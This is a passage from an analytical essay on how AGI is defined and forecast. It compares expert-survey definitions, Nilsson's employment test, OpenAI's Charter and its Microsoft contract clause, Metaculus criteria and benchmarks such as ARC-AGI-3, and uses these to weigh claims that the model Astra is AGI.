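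Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but Chen and colleagues could agree without changing their argument, because they require AI to match only most human abilities, not every one as he does.

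Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge it by. If she is right, nobody can judge that Astra falls short of AGI either, so her argument leads to a third position, which is to stop using the term.

### The case for dropping the term

Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term". Siegler thought Brockman then used it as marketing. Altman's and Brockman's remarks show that OpenAI's leaders use the term loosely, but the Forecasting Research Institute has written a precise definition.

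The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better argument in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They think no level of AI ability will transform the economy suddenly, because organisations take years or decades to adopt a new technology. If so, a company's announcement that it has reached AGI gives businesses and governments little guidance about what to do next.

This argument is persuasive about employment and growth but less so about harm, because the break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on any business adopting AI. However, the models that carried it out did not need to be AGI, so the break-in is no reason to keep the term.

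*Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, a forum post, makes a similar point about danger. An AI does not need to compose music or know art history to be dangerous, so matching people overall may not be the threshold that matters. The post adds that the term encourages people to dismiss a strong ability because an unrelated one is missing, or to compare a machine with the best expert in each field, a standard no human meets. The term may also lead them to think the real threshold is consciousness.

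Commenters suggested other definitions of "human-level". One took it to mean the level of an average person, and another anything from the 10th percentile upwards at the tasks under discussion. The post's author replied that nothing special happens when a machine overtakes half of humanity, because an AI with the abilities of someone with an IQ of 100 should not be much riskier than one at 95.

### What a forecast could use instead

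Tabooing a word, in the post's sense, means making the same claim without using it. This is a good way to find out whether two people disagree about the facts or only about the word. Chen and Marcus both accept that models perform very well on difficult tests, make strange mistakes and depend on people to set their tasks. Much of their dispute is about what to call such a system. They may still disagree on one factual question, how well models handle open-ended and unfamiliar work, which forecasters can ask about directly.

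If the Nature definition is right, AGI has already arrived and there is no point in forecasting it, but the definition doesn't give a date for its arrival. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini commented on Leiter Reports that AI had been at human level for more than two years, which would put its arrival before February 2024. The three tiers can't be used to check his claim, because any exact threshold would be arbitrary. An employer who accepted the definition would still want to know when a machine could do a particular job without supervision.

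One proposed replacement is PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, coined the term for AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It improves on "human-level" because it describes an effect people care about and leaves out abilities irrelevant to that effect. The forum post is favourable to the idea but raises the possibility that it sets the bar too high. The definition also needs numerical thresholds before anyone can settle a bet on it. If AI doubled the pace of research while people still ran the experiments, forecasters would disagree about whether that counted.

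The other option is to ask several narrower questions and give each its own date. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to match professionals at drafting contracts in 2027, at running year-long research projects in 2032 and at nursing in 2045. The average is about 2035, a year in which the forecaster expects none of the three to happen. A law firm needs the first date and a hospital needs the third, and neither would learn much from a forecast of "AGI by 2035". But a list of dates is harder to compare with other people's forecasts, and somebody still has to decide which tasks belong on it.

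## Definitions based on tasks and jobs

Forecasters who need a list of tasks usually take it from the work people already do. Governments keep detailed lists of occupations, and forecasters can compare the wage for each one with the cost of a machine. An AI system could satisfy some of the resulting definitions and fall far short of others, even though they look alike.

### Nilsson's employment test

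In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, in which "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). His sample of jobs included paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. The test therefore covers physical work, and both entry-level jobs and jobs that take years of training.

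He expected some colleagues to complain that this was far too difficult. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", because humans do all of those things.

In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, favoured Nilsson's test. It suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each important job. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no human could pass a long list of such exams, but thought an AGI could train itself for each one much faster than a person could, with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep.

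MIRI also points out that Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, then relaxed this to having "the capability to automate them", partly because many of the jobs would disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips had.

### The expert surveys

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts when machines would "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose a definition based on behaviour because they expected the phrase "human-level intelligence" to put some experts off. They also coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" so that nobody would associate the survey with an existing camp.

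One expert replied that they did not know what a "typical human" was. The wording is odd, because a typical human cannot do surgery, so a machine that only matched one at it would be no achievement. The phrase is more sensibly read as a typical member of each profession.

Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most". It could mean most professions, or the professions that most people work in. Suppose there are 100 professions, and the ten largest employ 60% of workers. A machine that could do only the other 90 could do most professions, but not the ones that most people work in.

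The later AI Impacts surveys kept the name HLMI but made the standard much stricter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the survey's individual tasks, feasible means that one of the best-funded laboratories could build the machine within a year if it chose to.

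Grace and colleagues define full automation of labour in almost the same words as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but for occupations instead of tasks. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The researchers they surveyed nevertheless expected it about 70 years later. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or assumed that employers had to adopt the machines, despite being instructed otherwise. Either way, some respondents were probably not applying the definitions as written.

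Both definitions refer to "machines" in the plural, so a large collection of specialised machines could satisfy them even if none of them was an AGI. MIRI imagined a similar system, a "Kludge AI" that combined many narrow programs. It did not count this as general intelligence because the system might be unable to handle new kinds of problem or apply what it had learned in one field to another.

### Newer definitions

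OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the only main definition that puts autonomy first. The Charter does not explain how to measure "most".

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the most detailed. It uses 2025 performance to define "the 90th percentile professional human employee", so the standard does not rise if people later get better at their jobs, perhaps by using AI. But the institute asked its panel when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, rather than asking directly when AI would meet the definition. The two dates could differ because the panel could be slow to agree or could be wrong.

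The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, also forecasts a narrower milestone called an automated coder. This is an AI that could do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing its entire coding staff. It would qualify even if it were useless at law or nursing. The group cares about this ability because it could speed up the development of better AI.

| Definition | Whose performance | How much work | Physical work | Price limit | Autonomy | Feasible or in use |
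|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Acceptable work by people in each job | A fraction of all jobs | Included | None | Must automate the job | Feasible |
| Müller and Bostrom | "A typical human" | Most professions | Not excluded | None | Not stated | Must exist |
| HLMI | Better than human workers | Every task | Not excluded | Cheaper than people | Unaided | Feasible |
| Full automation of labour | Better than human workers | Every occupation | Not excluded | Cheaper than people | Unaided | Feasible |
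| OpenAI's Charter | Better than "humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | None | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than nine in ten professionals in 2025 | 90% of useful tasks in every non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times the cost of people | Not stated | On sale |
| Automated coder | A company's coding staff | All coding at an AGI company | Excluded | None stated | Replaces the staff | Must exist, but need not be on sale |

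### What the price clause does

The argument that AI is already cheap is relevant to HLMI and full automation of labour, because both definitions require machines to cost less than people. But they require this for every task or occupation, and a low average price does not show that.

Suppose an office has 100 tasks. People charge $50 for each of the first 99 and $100 for the last, or $5,050 in total. An AI system charges $1 for each of the first 99 and $1,000 for the last, or $1,099 in total. The AI costs less than a quarter as much as the people, but it does not meet the HLMI standard because a person is cheaper for one task. It is unclear whether the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost applies to the whole job or to each task. The AI is within that limit for the whole job, but it costs ten times as much as a person for the last task.

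A price limit also means that AI could meet the definition of HLMI and later stop meeting it without becoming less intelligent. Suppose the last task costs $55 for a machine, nearly all of it for computing, and $60 for a person. If computing prices rose by 19%, as rents for some AI chips did in the two years to late 2026, the machine would cost about $65 and people would be cheaper again. The same could happen if workers accepted lower wages to keep their jobs.

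Foresight Institute raises the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that people could still have useful work even if machines were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or teach four lessons, while a person can write one report or teach two lessons. Teaching four lessons takes the machine an hour, in which it could have written ten reports, while a person would need two hours and could have written only two. If machine time is scarce, people should do the teaching.

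But in that case buyers would bid up the price of machine time until a lesson from a person was cheaper, and machines would no longer meet the HLMI standard. HLMI therefore requires machines to be plentiful as well as capable. The law also doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on.

### One system and several verdicts

Whether an AI system counts as human-level can depend as much on a threshold such as "most" or "every" as on the system itself. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs with 20 tasks each, and an AI system can do 85% of all the tasks better and more cheaply than people. The remaining 15% might be three tasks in every job, or every task in 15 of the jobs.

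| Rule | AI does 17 of the 20 tasks in every job | AI does all 20 tasks in 85 jobs and none in the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | Met | Met |
| 80% of tasks | Met | Met |
| Most jobs | Not met, since it can do no whole job | Met |
| 90% of tasks in every job | Not met | Not met |
| Every task | Not met | Not met |

If the 15 jobs the AI cannot do in the last column were all physical, the Forecasting Research Institute would ignore them. The system could then count as AGI even if it could not cook, clean or nurse, provided that it was for sale and good enough at everything else.

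Some work may not divide into tasks this neatly. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* observes that AI systems complete tasks while people pursue goals, and recommends watching for systems that pursue goals flexibly. For example, an employee who notices that a report is no longer needed has done useful work that would not appear on a list of reports to write.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

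For several years, a definition of AGI had direct financial consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The companies therefore needed a way to decide when that had happened, and the Charter's wording was too vague for a contract.

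heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit, and that The Information revealed the definition in December 2024. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure came from what OpenAI had promised investors, not from an estimate of what a generally intelligent machine would earn.

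Other accounts describe this clause differently. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives the figure as revenue, which a company could reach while losing money. heise online reports that a model would count once it generated the profit, whereas the wording that Willison quotes requires only the ability to do so. Whether a model had that ability would have been open to dispute, because nobody can observe a profit that a system could make but has not made.

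The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with contracts that have clearer triggers. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money after a disaster, increasingly depend on measurements such as wind speed at a particular place. Payments in drug company mergers may depend on whether the US regulator approves a medicine by a certain date. Actual profits would be nearly as easy to check, but a narrow system for selling advertisements might also earn $100 billion.

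In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also reduced what it could lose by keeping its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. But verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share arrangement with Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if they had not already expired in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service also lasted only until AGI.

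In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition was unchanged, but two months later they removed its main financial effects. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

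It was easier for Brockman to welcome people to "the AGI era" in September because the clause had ended. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel and could have changed how much OpenAI paid Microsoft. By September, a declaration would not have changed either company's payments, so his remark is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have been willing to defend before a panel.

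### Whether jobs are a stable target

Technology changes jobs as well as replacing workers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, argues that a new technology often changes the whole process of doing the work instead of doing what people did. Comparing AI with people may therefore reveal little about how useful it will be.

MIRI notes that Google mapped almost every road and parking lot in great detail before building its early driverless car, and called this a cheat. A car that relies on such maps could replace a taxi driver in a mapped city without being able to cope with unfamiliar roads as the driver can.

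People also move to new tasks. In another piece for the OECD, José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence, lists some of these, including setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them and preparing their training material. If AI can do 90 of 100 existing tasks and people then take on 30 new ones that it cannot do, the share it can do falls from 90% to 69%, even though it has lost no ability.

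Nilsson's answer was to test whether machines could do a job, even if nobody does it any more. The Forecasting Research Institute's use of 2025 performance helps similarly, but it does not clearly fix the list of occupations. Fixing the list as well would give forecasters a stable target but make the forecast less useful over time, because a machine that could do all the work of 2025 might not be able to do the work people are paid for in 2045.

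### How much of the work is "most"

Forecasters have no agreed way to measure "most economically valuable work", and could count tasks, hours or wages. The 15% of tasks that the imagined system cannot do might account for 55% of wages, because they are the most difficult decisions. The system could then do 85% of tasks but only 45% of the work measured by wages, so whether it meets OpenAI's definition would depend on which measure OpenAI meant.

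MIRI defends imprecise definitions by pointing out that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars long before they had exact definitions of either. This is a good defence for researchers, who can improve a definition as they learn more, but it is less helpful for settling a bet or a contract. The weighting of different kinds of work would matter less if AI were far past the threshold, because a system that could do 95% of work by every reasonable measure could clearly do most of it.

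A definition that covers every task doesn't need to weight them, but a single exception can keep it from being met. If machines did everything better and more cheaply than people except tune pianos, HLMI would not have arrived, though almost everybody would already be living with its effects.

The best defence of "every" is that the last few tasks may not be trivial. If they include approving every major decision, companies still need people in charge, and the economy can grow only as fast as those people work. The Forecasting Research Institute's 90% rule avoids the piano problem but could be met while people still have to approve those decisions. Asking which tasks remain, as well as how many, would help.

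### Which definitions AI is said to meet

Brockman's remarks in September come closest to a claim that AI has met OpenAI's Charter definition. Business Standard reports test results relevant to that claim. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. OpenAI said that, given a goal, Astra could update records, research a topic or build a website largely on its own.

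This is good evidence that AI is becoming more autonomous, but it does not show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. The tests do not weight tasks by their economic value, and they leave out physical jobs, which the Charter does not exclude. The tasks are also not a representative sample of the economy, so a score above 50% does not mean that Astra outperforms people at "most" work.

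The broadest evidence about office tasks comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They selected more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation, and experienced workers evaluated AI models' work over 60,000 times. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Progress was gradual across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

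None of the definitions in the table states how often AI must succeed at a task to count as able to do it, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether AI can do "every task". If the models succeeded at every task 70% of the time, an employer who required a 90% success rate would conclude that they could do none of the tasks, while one who required 50% would conclude that they could do all of them. A 70% success rate therefore does not mean that the models can do 70% of tasks.

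Mertens and colleagues also counted work as successful if it was minimally sufficient, a standard far below the 90th percentile, and they chose only tasks that a language model could attempt. Their results support the view that AI can help with a very wide range of office work, but they cannot show that it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, let alone HLMI. GDPval used a higher standard, comparing AI with experienced professionals, but covered only 44 occupations.

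*Keep the Future Human* divides general-purpose AI into grades. It places OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in the "human-competitive" grade, for systems that perform tasks at an average human level, and suggests that o3, with the right tools, might be "expert-competitive" in mathematics, programming and some sciences. It lists no examples of the top grade, full AGI, which it defines as doing roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or above expert level. Newer models have since overtaken all of its examples, but Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench suggests that AI had still not reached the top grade in September 2026.

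## Definitions based on benchmarks

A forecasting question needs a rule that somebody can apply on the day it closes. Judges could argue over whether an AI system can do "most economically valuable work", but a benchmark gives a score they can compare with a threshold. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people also define AGI by how a system works inside, by its economic effects or by "vibes". Vibes would be even harder to use to resolve a question. However, an AI system can reach the required benchmark score without having the ability that the forecasters cared about.

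### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus runs the two best-known questions of this kind. An early version of the first, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, describes AGI as difficult to define and lists tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. Metaculus now calls a system that passes them "weakly general". The second question is about the "first general AI system" and has harder tests. Its criteria are listed in full in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money.

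| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Claimed for GPT-4.5, but disputable |
| | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the meaning of pronouns | Probably met |
| | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met by GPT-4, but outsiders cannot check the training data |
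| | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Outstanding |
| First general AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Outstanding |
| | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | Outstanding |
| | Score 75% in every subject of a broad question-and-answer exam, and 90% on average | Average met, but single subjects are a problem |
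| | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions for weakly general AI as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 with meeting one each, which left only the Atari game.

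His first two examples are debatable. The judges who often took GPT-4.5 for a human were students and paid online participants who chatted for five minutes, whereas Metaculus's administrators have said they expect well-informed judges who ask difficult questions. In a Winograd schema such as "The bottle would not fit in the bag because it was too big", "it" means the bottle, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the bag. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original set of schemas and under 80% on a harder set, so a later model is a better candidate than GPT-3.

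### The last room in the pyramid

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms. A program that learns to finish quickly might therefore never enter the other nine, so finishing the level is not enough to meet the Metaculus criterion, which requires exploring all 24.

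General-purpose models have done badly at *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0, compared with 4,753 for a human. It correctly identified that it should fetch the key but could not carry out the moves. GPT-4o is now an old model, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed *Pokémon FireRed*. But players can mostly take their time over decisions in *Pokémon*, while a badly timed jump in *Montezuma's Revenge* is fatal.

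Programs built for exploring games do much better, but they are slow. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares two of them, which reached all 24 rooms in 60% and 62% of runs. Their median successful runs took 43 million and 42 million frames. Metaculus allows 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, so the typical successful run took nearly twice the limit.

Neither program could sit a mathematics exam either. Both Metaculus questions require "a single unified software system", which must be able to explain its answers in the exam or describe what it is doing in the game. This stops a developer from combining a game-playing program with a chatbot and calling the result general. The results of Mollick's three models cannot be combined either, though a current model could probably pass all three of those tests by itself. If a language model wrote and ran its own game-playing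 program, the judges would have to decide whether the model had learned the game or had only built another program that did.

These conditions make the question easier to settle, but they can give slightly absurd results. An AI system could prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century and still not count as "weakly general" because it had not explored every room in a 1984 video game. A system could also qualify by passing all four tests and yet be useless at most office work.

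### The robot and the exam

The two-hour Turing test is much harder than the one GPT-4.5 passed. Judges are told to ask questions that favour the human participants, and they can send pictures and recordings as well as text. One well-designed demonstration would be enough to meet this requirement.

The model car makes the second question partly about robotics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes how Anthropic's models have improved at controlling a robot dog. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and people using it took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. This is fast progress, but telling a robot dog where to walk is much easier than fitting small plastic parts together. Metaculus lets the developer supply any appropriate robot hands but, as 80,000 Hours objected, good enough ones may not exist.

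Leading models passed the exam's required 90% average some time ago, but the required 75% in every subject may be impossible to reach in some subjects because some of the official answers are wrong. If 30% of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 70% and fail.

APPS shows that a benchmark can become obsolete before anybody uses it to settle a forecasting question. Current models would probably pass it, because they solve much harder programming problems, but developers now seldom report their APPS scores.

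The second question can also resolve without a public test, through either a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" does not qualify, because he did not claim that Astra met these criteria. Metaculus still lists both questions as open, with median dates of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first general system.

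### A profile of ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, led the creation of both the exam and APPS. In October 2025, he and more than 30 colleagues, including Marcus, proposed a more systematic definition. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person.

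The definition has ten parts, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, because they could not carry what they learned in one conversation into the next without outside help.

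Scoring ten abilities separately is a better guide than one overall test because it shows where a system is weak, but the total can hide the weakness. A system that was perfect at everything else but could not form memories would score 90%, which sounds nearly human, yet it would start each day at work with no memory of the previous ones. The total also depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%.

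Astra seems to have much the same weakness. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) points out that Astra invents useful shorthand while solving a puzzle but does not keep it for the next one.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework rates a system's performance and breadth separately, and sets no overall pass mark for AGI. The lowest level above "no AI" is "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everybody. Each level has a narrow form and a general form, so a chess program can be rated "superhuman" in the narrow form. Google DeepMind rated the chatbots of 2023 as general but only "emerging".

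The word "skilled" avoids Müller and Bostrom's difficulty with the "typical human". A machine that translates Italian should be compared with people who know Italian, because the median adult in most countries cannot translate it at all.

Google DeepMind's framework improves the terms used to describe AI more than it improves measurement, because it has no fixed set of tests and somebody still has to decide which tasks a general system must do. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the market research firm Forrester, shows how easily the meanings of the labels can change. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it could learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester's analysts accepted that the learning lasted only for one session, that the collaboration was unreliable and that Astra needed close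 supervision. None of this establishes that Astra matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which is what "competent" means in Google DeepMind's framework.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He distinguishes this from "full AGI", which could do everything the most exceptional human minds can. Huxiu reports that Legg proposed the term "AGI" in 2001 as a book title, and that he and his colleagues learned only years later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

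Legg's suggested test has two stages. The AI first takes a large set of tests on which researchers know how people perform. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. The second stage protects well against developers who prepare for known tests, but it is a poor rule for a forecast because the result depends on how hard the team looks and whether they agree about what people can typically do.

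### Learning as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, considers learning more important than existing skill. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can, as efficiently as they can. A model that had memorised every skill in its training data would not qualify if it learned new ones less efficiently than people.

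ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and confirmed that people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Programs are scored against this baseline, so one that finds the solution only after thousands of random moves scores badly.

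After ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize gave the best score by a leading model as 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the launch. All three results used the standard harness. ARC Prize made the scoring more generous in April, before the July and September results. The speed of the rise was not a complete surprise, since traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had given a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before January 2027.

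### Astra's two scores

Astra's two scores come from harnesses that differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in its memory. ARC Prize tested Astra under both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
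|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning turned off than in the standard harness with its reasoning at the maximum. On the games it solved in both, it was also about 3.7 times as fast in the adapter and used half as many tokens. In the standard harness, it presumably spent much of its effort repeating reasoning it had already done.

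A fair comparison between models needs scores from the same harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since customers can also keep the model's reasoning. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, although its human players kept their memories.

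OpenAI stood to benefit from the change. Five weeks before Astra came out, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated what Sol could do. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

The effect may not be limited to OpenAI's models. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with its official 30.16%. The developers are making this claim about their own product, and ARC Prize has not verified it. If the claim is right, models with very different scores in the standard harness score much closer together when they have better software around them.

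### What the scores leave open

Running with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and it reports that this expectation was wrong.

Astra was much less efficient with money. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. At $17.78 a game, the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for people to complete about 1,060 games, far more than the benchmark contains. ARC Prize adds that most of the human fee is for time and willingness, and that the energy a brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. But an employer can't hire a person for that amount. Astra has matched people at these games by the standard of human-level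 at any cost, but not at human cost.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Its reason is that the games are small, have fixed rules and definite goals, and always respond to the same action in the same way. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds. The benchmark's one kind of puzzle is a small part of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire.

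In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Walsh describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency. He thinks that because AGI is general, there will probably never be a single test for it.

### Comparing Astra with many tests

If no single test is enough, one response is to use all of them. On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society published a table that compares Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed. They include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain by how they built the machine. Others are physical, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never seen.

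Several of these tests had not been tried on Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. It was also cautious about a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. Metaculus's single-system condition raises the same issue, since several systems together may be able to do things that none of them can do alone.

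The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. Diario TI points out that this does not prove Astra is not AGI, because a missing test does not count as a failure. That is fair, but it makes the table more useful as a list of experiments to run than as a verdict.

### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

The AGI Society's table includes the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage drew up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Four concern books, films and documents: following the plot of a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three are more technical: learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The other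 three are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human help.

Marcus and Brundage set the threshold at eight of the ten tasks, which they considered strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A system that did the first seven would still have to match a prize-winner in at least one field. A reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that most of the tasks require above-average intelligence or a degree of creativity that is rare in people. This objection holds for the three prize-level tasks but is less persuasive for following a film.

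Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is relevant to the video-game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematical task. Neither is quite enough to complete the task, because most video games are not turn-based puzzles and one proof is not the whole mathematical literature. Marcus's own estimate of one or two tasks is therefore reasonable for these two, but somebody still needs to test Astra on the more ordinary tasks.

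### Moving the goalposts

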